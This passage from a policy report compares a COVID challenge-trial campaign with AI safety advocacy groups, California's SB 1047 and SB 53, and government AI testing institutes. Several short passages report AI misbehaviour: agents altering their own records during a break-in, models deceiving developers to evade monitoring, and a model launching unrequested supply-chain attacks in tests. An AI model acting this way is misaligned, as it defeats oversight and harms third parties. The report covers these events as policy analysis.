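Other critics doubted that challenge trials would save any time. AVAC, an HIV-prevention group, replied to the July open letter with its *Statement on Human Challenge Studies for COVID-19 Vaccine Development* (2020), which called the evidence for faster vaccines "thin to non-existent". It argued that regulators would still want safety data from thousands of people and that conventional trials had already begun. AVAC also feared that infecting people on purpose would deepen mistrust of science, especially among people of colour, whom researchers had abused in the past. It accepted that the ethics might change if infections fell too low for conventional trials to be possible. Kahn, Henry and colleagues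 (2020) again opposed challenge trials in *For now, it's unethical to use human challenge studies*, published in October, nine days after Britain announced its trial.

Supporters pointed to volunteers' consent and the low risk to young, healthy people. The British team set its limit at the risk facing a 30-year-old with no known risk factors, which Rosenheck puts at one death for every 250,000 people infected and one hospital admission for every 4,902. But as estimates of the risk of death fell, doctors were learning more about long COVID, whose risk nobody could yet quantify. Supporters also thought a trial would be useful even after the first vaccines arrived. In *UK to test vaccines on volunteers deliberately infected with Covid 19*, Cookson quotes the Oxford ethicist Dominic Wilkinson, who argued that the earliest vaccines were "unlikely to be the best".

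The British researchers exposed 36 volunteers to the virus, and 18 became infected. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* reports no serious adverse events, though 15 of the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell or found it distorted. The result is reassuring but can't settle the argument about safety, because with only 18 people infected, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as about 15%.

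### Did the campaign lead to the trial, or to faster vaccines?

Alok Sharma, then Britain's business secretary, announced the trials in a written statement to Parliament on October 20, 2020, describing them as part of the effort to get a vaccine as soon as possible (Sharma, 2020). The government committed £33.6 million and planned to begin in January and have results by May 2021, according to Reuters' *UK backs COVID-19 vaccine trials that infect volunteers* (2020). The first volunteers did not enter the study until March 6, 2021, according to the dates in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, after American and British regulators had authorized the first vaccines in December.

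The government may well have run the challenge trial without 1Day Sooner's campaign. By May 2020, weeks after 1Day Sooner began, Kate Bingham, head of the government's Vaccine Taskforce, had asked the respiratory researcher Garth Rapeport to explore the idea. Rosenheck attributes the trial to researchers with experience of such studies, government money and political interest, and hVIVO, a company that runs challenge trials and expected to profit from this one. The evidence that 1Day Sooner influenced the decision is therefore "sequence only", meaning that the decision came after the campaign began.

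1Day Sooner's help with recruitment better qualifies as "documented use". Fortune (2020) reported that hVIVO and its parent company said they were working with 1Day Sooner but also running their own recruitment. The group probably made volunteers easier to find and presented the trial to the public more sympathetically.

In the United States, the NIH had started preparing for a possible challenge trial before 1Day Sooner published its open letter. Anthony Fauci, who led the agency's infectious disease institute, said in mid-June, a month before the letter, that it was making doses of the virus for such a trial. In August he announced a contract to manufacture a strain, but he called challenge trials "Plan C or D", and the NIH never ran one.

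1Day Sooner had no visible effect on when the first vaccines arrived. The Cato Institute's *Human Challenge Trials Were a Missed Opportunity* blames governments for this. Moderna needed two days in January 2020 to produce its vaccine, then spent months on trials while thousands of willing volunteers waited. But the British team needed about ten months to set up a challenge trial, from Bingham's request to the first infection. At that pace, a team starting in March 2020 would have infected its first volunteer in January 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines, and would still have had to begin testing one.

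Supporters can reply that a more determined government would have moved faster, and that the world was lucky. If the first vaccines had failed, or if infections had fallen too low for ordinary trials, a challenge trial that was ready to start could have saved many lives. The campaign was a reasonable precaution, even though neither of these things happened.

### Asking for permission and asking for restraint

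1Day Sooner needed only one government to agree, so once Britain did, the American refusal could not stop the trial there. A group that wants a pause in AI development needs every leading developer to comply, because a single refusal gives the others a reason to carry on. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 when it dropped its own promise to pause.

Consent also works differently in AI advocacy. A challenge trial volunteer accepts a risk to their own health and stays in quarantine to avoid infecting others. Nobody can accept the risk of an AI catastrophe on everyone else's behalf. AI groups therefore argue that companies are endangering people without their consent. Because that argument applies to the whole public, it doesn't give any group of supporters a special right to speak.

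| Group | Whom it speaks for | What it mainly asks for | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Day Sooner | People willing to join infection trials | Permission and preparation for trials | The NIH; the British Parliament |
| Encode | Young people, at first | AI safety laws | American legislators |
| Center for AI Safety | No membership; it gathers experts' signatures | Priority for the risk of extinction | Governments and the public |
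| Future of Life Institute | No membership; it gathers public signatures | Limits on the most powerful AI | Developers and governments |
| PauseAI | Volunteers in local groups | An international pause | Governments and developers |
| ControlAI | Citizens who contact their representatives | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | Legislators, especially in Britain |
| The Midas Project | No membership | Openness, and kept promises | AI companies |

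Encode comes closest to representing an identifiable group. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, as an organization of students who argued that their generation would live longest with the results of today's decisions about AI. But unlike 1Day Sooner's volunteers, young people had not signed up in large numbers to be represented by it. PauseAI's members give up their time and sometimes protest in the street, so they have shown more commitment than most people who sign a letter, but they face the same danger as everyone else.

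ControlAI is closer to 1Day Sooner in making a narrow request. It asks British parliamentarians, one at a time, to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and by December 2025 more than 100 had done so. But a signature is a much smaller commitment than the £33.6 million Britain spent on its challenge trials.

The groups also differ greatly in wealth. 1Day Sooner had received $7.1 million in grants by February 2023, according to EA Forum's *1Day Sooner*. The Future of Life Institute has a small staff, but in 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million.

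### Public letters and report cards

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No major developer announced a pause. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not present the delay as a response to the letter, which he complained lacked technical detail. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year. The letter had more success with politicians. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act cited it when they called for an international summit on AI.

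The Center for AI Safety asked for much less two months later. In a one-sentence statement, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which was easy because signing did not commit them to changing anything. The statement made the risk harder for governments to dismiss, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a major speech that September.

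The Future of Life Institute has since tried grading companies. For its AI Safety Index, first published in December 2024, a panel of independent experts gives the leading developers letter grades. Anthropic got the best grade in the first edition, a C, and Meta got an F. In the next edition, in July 2025, Anthropic's grade rose to C+ and Meta's to D.

The COVID Tracking Project used letter grades to push states to publish better data. A company can raise some of its marks by publishing more, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. But the experts also have to judge how well companies are preparing for dangers nobody has seen yet, which is much harder than checking whether a state reported its hospital figures. The institute changed the indicators between editions, so a higher grade does not necessarily mean a safer company. Unless a company says it changed something because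 of its grade, any improvement is "sequence only".

### PauseAI's complaint about Google

PauseAI tried to hold Google to a single promise, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, to be open about how it tested its most powerful models. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report near the end of April.

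PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitment. The signatories wanted Google to set firm deadlines for publishing its safety reports. Google said it had kept its promises.

The protest and the letter came too late to have caused the April report. Google published safety documents alongside Gemini 3 Pro that November, which was close to what PauseAI wanted. But journalists and other critics had made the same complaint in the spring, and Google did not credit PauseAI. The record shows only that the November documents followed PauseAI's campaign, not that the campaign caused them, and it shows no visible change for the earlier release.

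This campaign resembled 1Day Sooner's more than the pause letter did. Google could meet the demand alone, without giving up much, and anyone could check whether it had. The campaign also affected only when the public learned about the tests, not whether Google released the model.

### OpenAI needed permission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up that control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had a duty to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Unusually, the AI company needed permission from officials, so its critics only had to persuade them to withhold it.

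Many groups tried to influence OpenAI's restructuring. Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's request for a court order to block it. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, many with no special interest in AI safety, asked the state's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. The Midas Project published a collection of documents about OpenAI's leadership and later organized an open letter asking the company to explain its plans.

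On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman wrote that it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. OpenAI thus acknowledged outside influence on a larger matter than a late report. But Altman did not say which civic leaders had persuaded OpenAI, so the decision can't be credited to any single group.

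The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring of OpenAI on October 28, 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and it will also receive the embedded evaluators' unredacted findings.

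The groups' influence on these conditions is harder to show than their influence on OpenAI's May decision. The attorneys general would have reviewed the change anyway, and without the campaign they would probably still have demanded some protection for the charity, though perhaps less for safety. Musk was also fighting the change in court, with far more money than any of the nonprofits had. The result also fell short of what many critics wanted. Almost the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

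### OpenAI subpoenas its critics

In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for, among other things, his private messages about California's AI safety bill.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. This reasonably explains asking Encode about its links to Musk, but it is a weaker reason for requesting messages about a bill or for including The Midas Project, which had not joined the case. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote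 publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time that a small staff can hardly spare. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that insurers then refused to cover the organization because of the dispute. Whatever OpenAI intended, other small groups could see that criticizing the company might be expensive. 1Day Sooner also faced strong opposition, but its opponents were mostly ethicists and officials who responded with essays and statements.

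### Why the employees' letter is different

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They do the work that the letter is about, so they are not filling a gap from outside. They have power because they know things outsiders do not and companies can't easily replace them. OpenAI's staff showed how much power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. He was back within days.

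Like 1Day Sooner's volunteers, AI employees who sign public statements offer to take a personal risk, in their case the possible loss of a job or career. This makes them more convincing than signatories who risk nothing. But most of the danger in a challenge trial fell on volunteers who had consented to it, and AI employees can't consent on behalf of the people their work might harm.

Two months after the letter, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the industry to slow down. Its wording is similar to the letter's, so he probably knew of the letter, but this does not show that the letter changed his mind. He also had his own company's evidence of how fast AI was advancing, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the whole industry that summer. The evidence that the letter influenced Amodei is therefore "sequence only". Even if he clearly acknowledged its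 influence, that would be evidence of what employees can do, not of what small outside groups can do.

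## Which laws can be traced to small advocacy groups?

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is the frontier AI law with the clearest link to small advocacy groups. The legislature's record lists three groups as the bill's source. But SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047, which two of those groups had sponsored a year earlier and the governor had vetoed. The evidence of small groups' influence is weaker for New York's RAISE Act and for the US Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws. Campaigns in Washington and London for stricter rules produced no law.

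### What a sponsor does

In California, only a legislator can introduce a bill, and that legislator is called its author. A *sponsor* is an outside organization that proposes the bill or leads the campaign for it. Sponsors typically help draft the text, find expert witnesses for hearings, collect letters of support and answer objections as the bill changes. Committee staff publish analyses that name the sponsors and list the organizations that support or oppose the bill.

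The California Legislature's analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project under the heading "SOURCE". The listing is official evidence that the groups took part, so it counts as documented use. It doesn't show who wrote which clause, or whether the bill's author would have introduced a similar bill without them.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* names three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned mainly with economic policy.

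Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, gives some idea of what each group did. Economic Security came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford to train large models. Encode recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. The blogger assumes that the Center for AI Safety provided technical expertise. Wiener had been attending "AI salons" with researchers and activists in San Francisco, so he may have wanted a bill before any group offered him one.

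SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Before training a model, they would have needed the ability to shut it down.

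People other than the sponsors also shaped the bill. In June 2024 an Assembly committee recommended stronger protections for whistleblowers, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic also obtained changes and then gave the bill cautious support, and Elon Musk endorsed it.

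Most of the industry opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were at that stage either lobbying against the bill or members of trade groups that were, though members don't always share a trade group's position. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Opponents' exact spending on SB 1047 is unknown because California lobbying reports do not divide spending by bill.

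Both sides also fought over public opinion. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, respondents were told that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The American Prospect reports that 28% then supported the bill and 46% opposed it. In another poll, with wording agreed on by supporters and opponents, 62% were in favour and 25% against. The first result mostly reflects the loaded wording of the question.

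SB 1047 passed both houses by about three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

This reason looks weak in hindsight, because a year later Newsom signed a law that also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Astral Codex Ten's sources suspected that he had listened to wealthy donors, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election. The losing side has a motive to believe this, but Newsom probably accepted the second bill because it demanded far less than the first.

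### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts to study frontier AI. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, and the Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0 in May. In July he expanded the bill to include many of the working group's recommendations. Encode AI (2025), already a co-sponsor, welcomed the amendments as a "trust-but-verify" approach. The expanded bill drew more opposition and passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

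The sponsors' failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, therefore helped produce the 2025 law, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes the working group as a response to the veto of SB 1047. In the same statement, the office says that SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the law can be traced to the companies' own safety policies as well as to the groups that sponsored it.

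### What survived

The table compares the two texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general duty of care or ban on release; large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it |
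| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers must say how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
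| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first harmful violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty.

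The definition of a reportable incident changed even more than the deadline. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report a model that acted in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of their controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

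In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records, but nobody died. SB 1047 would have given OpenAI a strong reason to report the incident. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report it, though investigators might have seen the attempt to alter records as deception. The public can't check what OpenAI told the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

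The whistleblower clause doesn't protect contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) points out that this excludes outside auditors and people who test models by attacking them. Protected employees can take their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the clause doesn't mention outside safety groups. It would therefore be little help to employees fired over contact with such groups, as two former OpenAI researchers say they were.

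SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the state may learn about a danger without the public knowing. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

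CalCompute, Economic Security's idea for sharing the benefits of AI, is the part most easily traced to a single group. It was in both bills, but SB 53 sets up only a consortium to plan it, and even that depends on the legislature providing money. It still fared better than the safety groups' demand for independent audits.

### What opponents removed

SB 53 was stronger for most of the summer of 2025. The committee's analysis lists what Wiener took out or weakened in early September, and explains that he did so to address opponents' concerns:

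- Independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers; a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Assessments of the risks from internal use became confidential.

Under the categories used for the groups' influence, this counts as an acknowledged change, but the opponents were the ones who influenced it. The record doesn't link any of the sponsors' suggestions as clearly to a particular clause. California and Illinois later returned to audits in separate legislation.

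The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, both of which represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that a small company could also build a dangerous model, that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. No frontier developer is listed as an opponent under its own name.

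Anthropic is the only large frontier developer on the list of supporters. It wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This makes its support less impressive, because the law would require little change from Anthropic while binding competitors that might do less. The sponsors can also claim less credit, because the large developers would probably still have published safety policies without SB 53, at least for a while. But California would have had no power to punish a company for breaking its own policy.

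The list also includes unions, privacy groups, children's advocates and other AI safety organizations, such as Redwood Research, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Such lists can overstate how many separate organizations support a bill. Encode, for example, appears three times on this one, under three versions of its name.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is harder to trace because the state's records have no equivalent of California's "SOURCE" entry. In New York, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces a bill. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes led the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025, and Encode was among the groups that campaigned for it.

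The version that both houses passed was tougher than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for a later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed changes kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

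Hochul presented the act as building on California's framework, so the sponsors of SB 53 may have influenced New York's law in two opposite ways. The precedent they helped to create made it easier for a second state to act, but it also gave Hochul a weaker model to copy. Encode's direct influence is "sequence only" because the law followed its campaign, but neither Hochul nor the two legislators has publicly tied a provision to it. Bores had a background in computer science and his own interest in the subject, so New York might well have considered a similar bill without outside pressure.

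### The 99 to 1 vote

State laws are useful to these groups only if Congress does not override them with federal law, a power called *pre-emption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1.

AI safety groups, including Encode, campaigned against the ban, but so did many people with far more political influence. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter opposing it, and Republican governors objected to losing control over their own laws. Children's advocates and musicians feared it would weaken state laws on online safety and the copying of artists' voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed removing the ban, emphasized children and artists. The evidence that AI safety groups influenced the vote is therefore "sequence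 only", and the Senate would quite possibly have removed the ban without them.

Senators also disliked pre-emption less than the vote count suggests. Blackburn had briefly agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, before withdrawing. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz also voted to remove the ban.

Supporters of pre-emption soon tried again. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported in September that a ban was "back in play" in Congress. An attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill failed late in the year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal state laws, but a lawsuit or an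 act of Congress could still undo the laws the groups won.

Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let companies report incidents under federal rules that are at least as strict. Even a federal law with similar aims could therefore replace part of it.

### What both sides spend

The AI industry has much more money for lobbying than small advocacy groups do. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. That total covers everything clients wanted from the government on AI, not just opposition to safety laws. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, was among the companies whose spending grew fastest.

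Technology companies and investors have also started spending on elections. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, reports that Leading the Future began with at least $100 million. This political fund can raise and spend unlimited amounts, and its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Meta started its own political funds. In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

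In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. That was a fifth of what the opposing group, Leading the Future, started with, but far more than a typical advocacy group could raise.

Election spending can affect lawmaking without changing who wins. A state legislator who sees a fund attack the author of an AI law may decide not to write one. Anthropic's money could reassure some legislators, but it also makes the contest harder to present as small nonprofits against AI companies.

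### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy sought legislation in Congress rather than in the states. It wanted a licensing system for the most advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. This was much stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

The center's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It also ran eight briefings, which reached more than 150 congressional staff members, and an event where researchers demonstrated dangerous uses of AI. A former employee says three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to draft bills, including a bill that expanded the powers of a safety office. There is also documentation that three offices quoted its endorsements in press releases. This work did not produce the licensing law the center wanted.

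The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The former employee partly blames the center itself for hiring too quickly, putting people in unsuitable jobs and losing two founding members to disagreements over strategy. He also blames donors, who he thinks prefer research because its results are easier to measure and it is less likely to backfire. He estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy.

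Donors had reason to be careful, because a clumsy campaign is more likely than a weak research paper to turn an issue into a party dispute or commit a government to a bad law. The center also had a harder task than the sponsors of SB 53, who had a determined author for their bill, a state legislature dominated by one party, and a governor who had promised to act on AI. In Congress, the center first had to persuade staff to spend time on the subject.

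### Britain's missing bill

ControlAI's campaign in Britain shows that politicians can support a law in principle without passing it. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and ControlAI has gathered signatures in Parliament, but the government has not introduced a frontier AI bill.

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have little power to force a law through. The British government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and bills from individual members rarely become law without its help. Even a hundred sympathetic parliamentarians can mostly only ask ministers to act, whereas one committed senator could carry SB 53 through California's legislature. ControlAI was also asking for something Labour had already promised, so even a bill would have been hard to credit to the campaign.

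The political mood had also changed. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, which France called an "AI Action Summit". There, US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank, suggests that when governments lose interest, campaigners should make better arguments, find policies that also serve governments' other goals, and have proposals ready for when interest returns. California's experience supports the last suggestion. When the working group's report gave Wiener an opening, he already had a bill under way and sponsors who had spent two years on the subject. The signatures ControlAI has collected could help in the same way if the British government suddenly changes its mind, but they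 can't replace a worked-out bill.

### Are these groups really small outsiders?

Critics say the groups are a well-funded lobby. A few donors fund much of the field, and its people move between organizations that appear separate on a list of supporters. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A year later he spoke for Encode. The groups also have powerful allies. Musk backed SB 1047, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was then advising Musk's AI company on safety.

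A related charge was that SB 1047 was a plot by large AI companies to burden smaller competitors. Supporters had a good answer, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten reports that Hendrycks also gave up about $20 million in shares of an AI company after critics called them a conflict of interest. But Anthropic supported SB 53 and later spent money on politics, so supporters can no longer rebut every version of the charge by pointing to opposition from large companies.

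The groups' supporters reply to the broader objection that the groups are tiny compared with the companies they want to regulate. The spending figures support this, and so does the outcome of SB 53, whose opponents got much of what they wanted even though its sponsors had the support of an author, a friendly working group and a large developer. Supporters can also cite the jointly worded poll on SB 1047 as a sign that the groups were asking for something most Californians wanted.

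The critics are still right that relying on a few donors gives those donors a lot of influence. The Center for AI Policy asked for the strictest law of any group described here, and it closed when its funding ended. Donors can influence the law without writing a bill if they can decide which groups survive to sponsor one. California partly addresses this problem by naming a bill's sponsors in a "SOURCE" entry, but the entry doesn't list the sponsors' funders.

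## Are governments taking over this work?

The COVID Tracking Project stopped counting tests once official data was good enough. Governments have not taken over AI safety work in the same way. Britain has a well-funded public testing body, but it needs developers' consent, as METR does. The European Union can legally require developers to give it access. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, gives its testing body about $10 million a year, and that body has stopped publishing its evaluations.

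| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Before release, by agreement | None |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Small; no permanent head in November 2026 | $10 million a year | Before and after release, by agreement | None |
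| EU AI Office | More than 125 people, for all its tasks | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand it for models offered in Europe | Can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model |

### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organization inside Britain's science and technology department. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, and leading developers let it test models before release. Its interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and several of its senior scientists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for testing and technical standards but gives no period for the spending.

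In cybersecurity, the institute can now do more than most nonprofits. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The institute published these results on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

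The institute also has direct access to the prime minister, whose AI adviser is its chief technology officer. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's finding of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. METR, which had measured Anthropic's acceleration only weeks earlier, has to go through the press, legislators and officials to reach a head of government.

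Burnham responded in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) by asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute's position is limited because companies can legally refuse, though they would probably find it harder to refuse the British government than to refuse a nonprofit, since they may want public contracts or help against hackers.

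The government also receives benefits from AI companies that it could lose. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will run partly on up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The free tokens METR receives raise the same concern on a smaller scale.

### The American center

The American body has had three names in three years. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, described it in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). He said Congress had neither authorized nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department ran it on "couch change" from its own budget. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join, and he thought one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because he was on loan from Stanford.

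The institute could not make rules. Companies had agreed in 2023 to let the government test their new models before release, mainly for dangers to national security. Reich thought this had been easy to negotiate because it let the companies say they were not just evaluating themselves, and might help protect them from liability after a disaster. The staff worried about looking like a certification agency and kept explaining that their few narrow tests did not show that a model was safe.

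In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), and the center then became CAISSI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

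The name changes came with no new powers, though the center still has access to models. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

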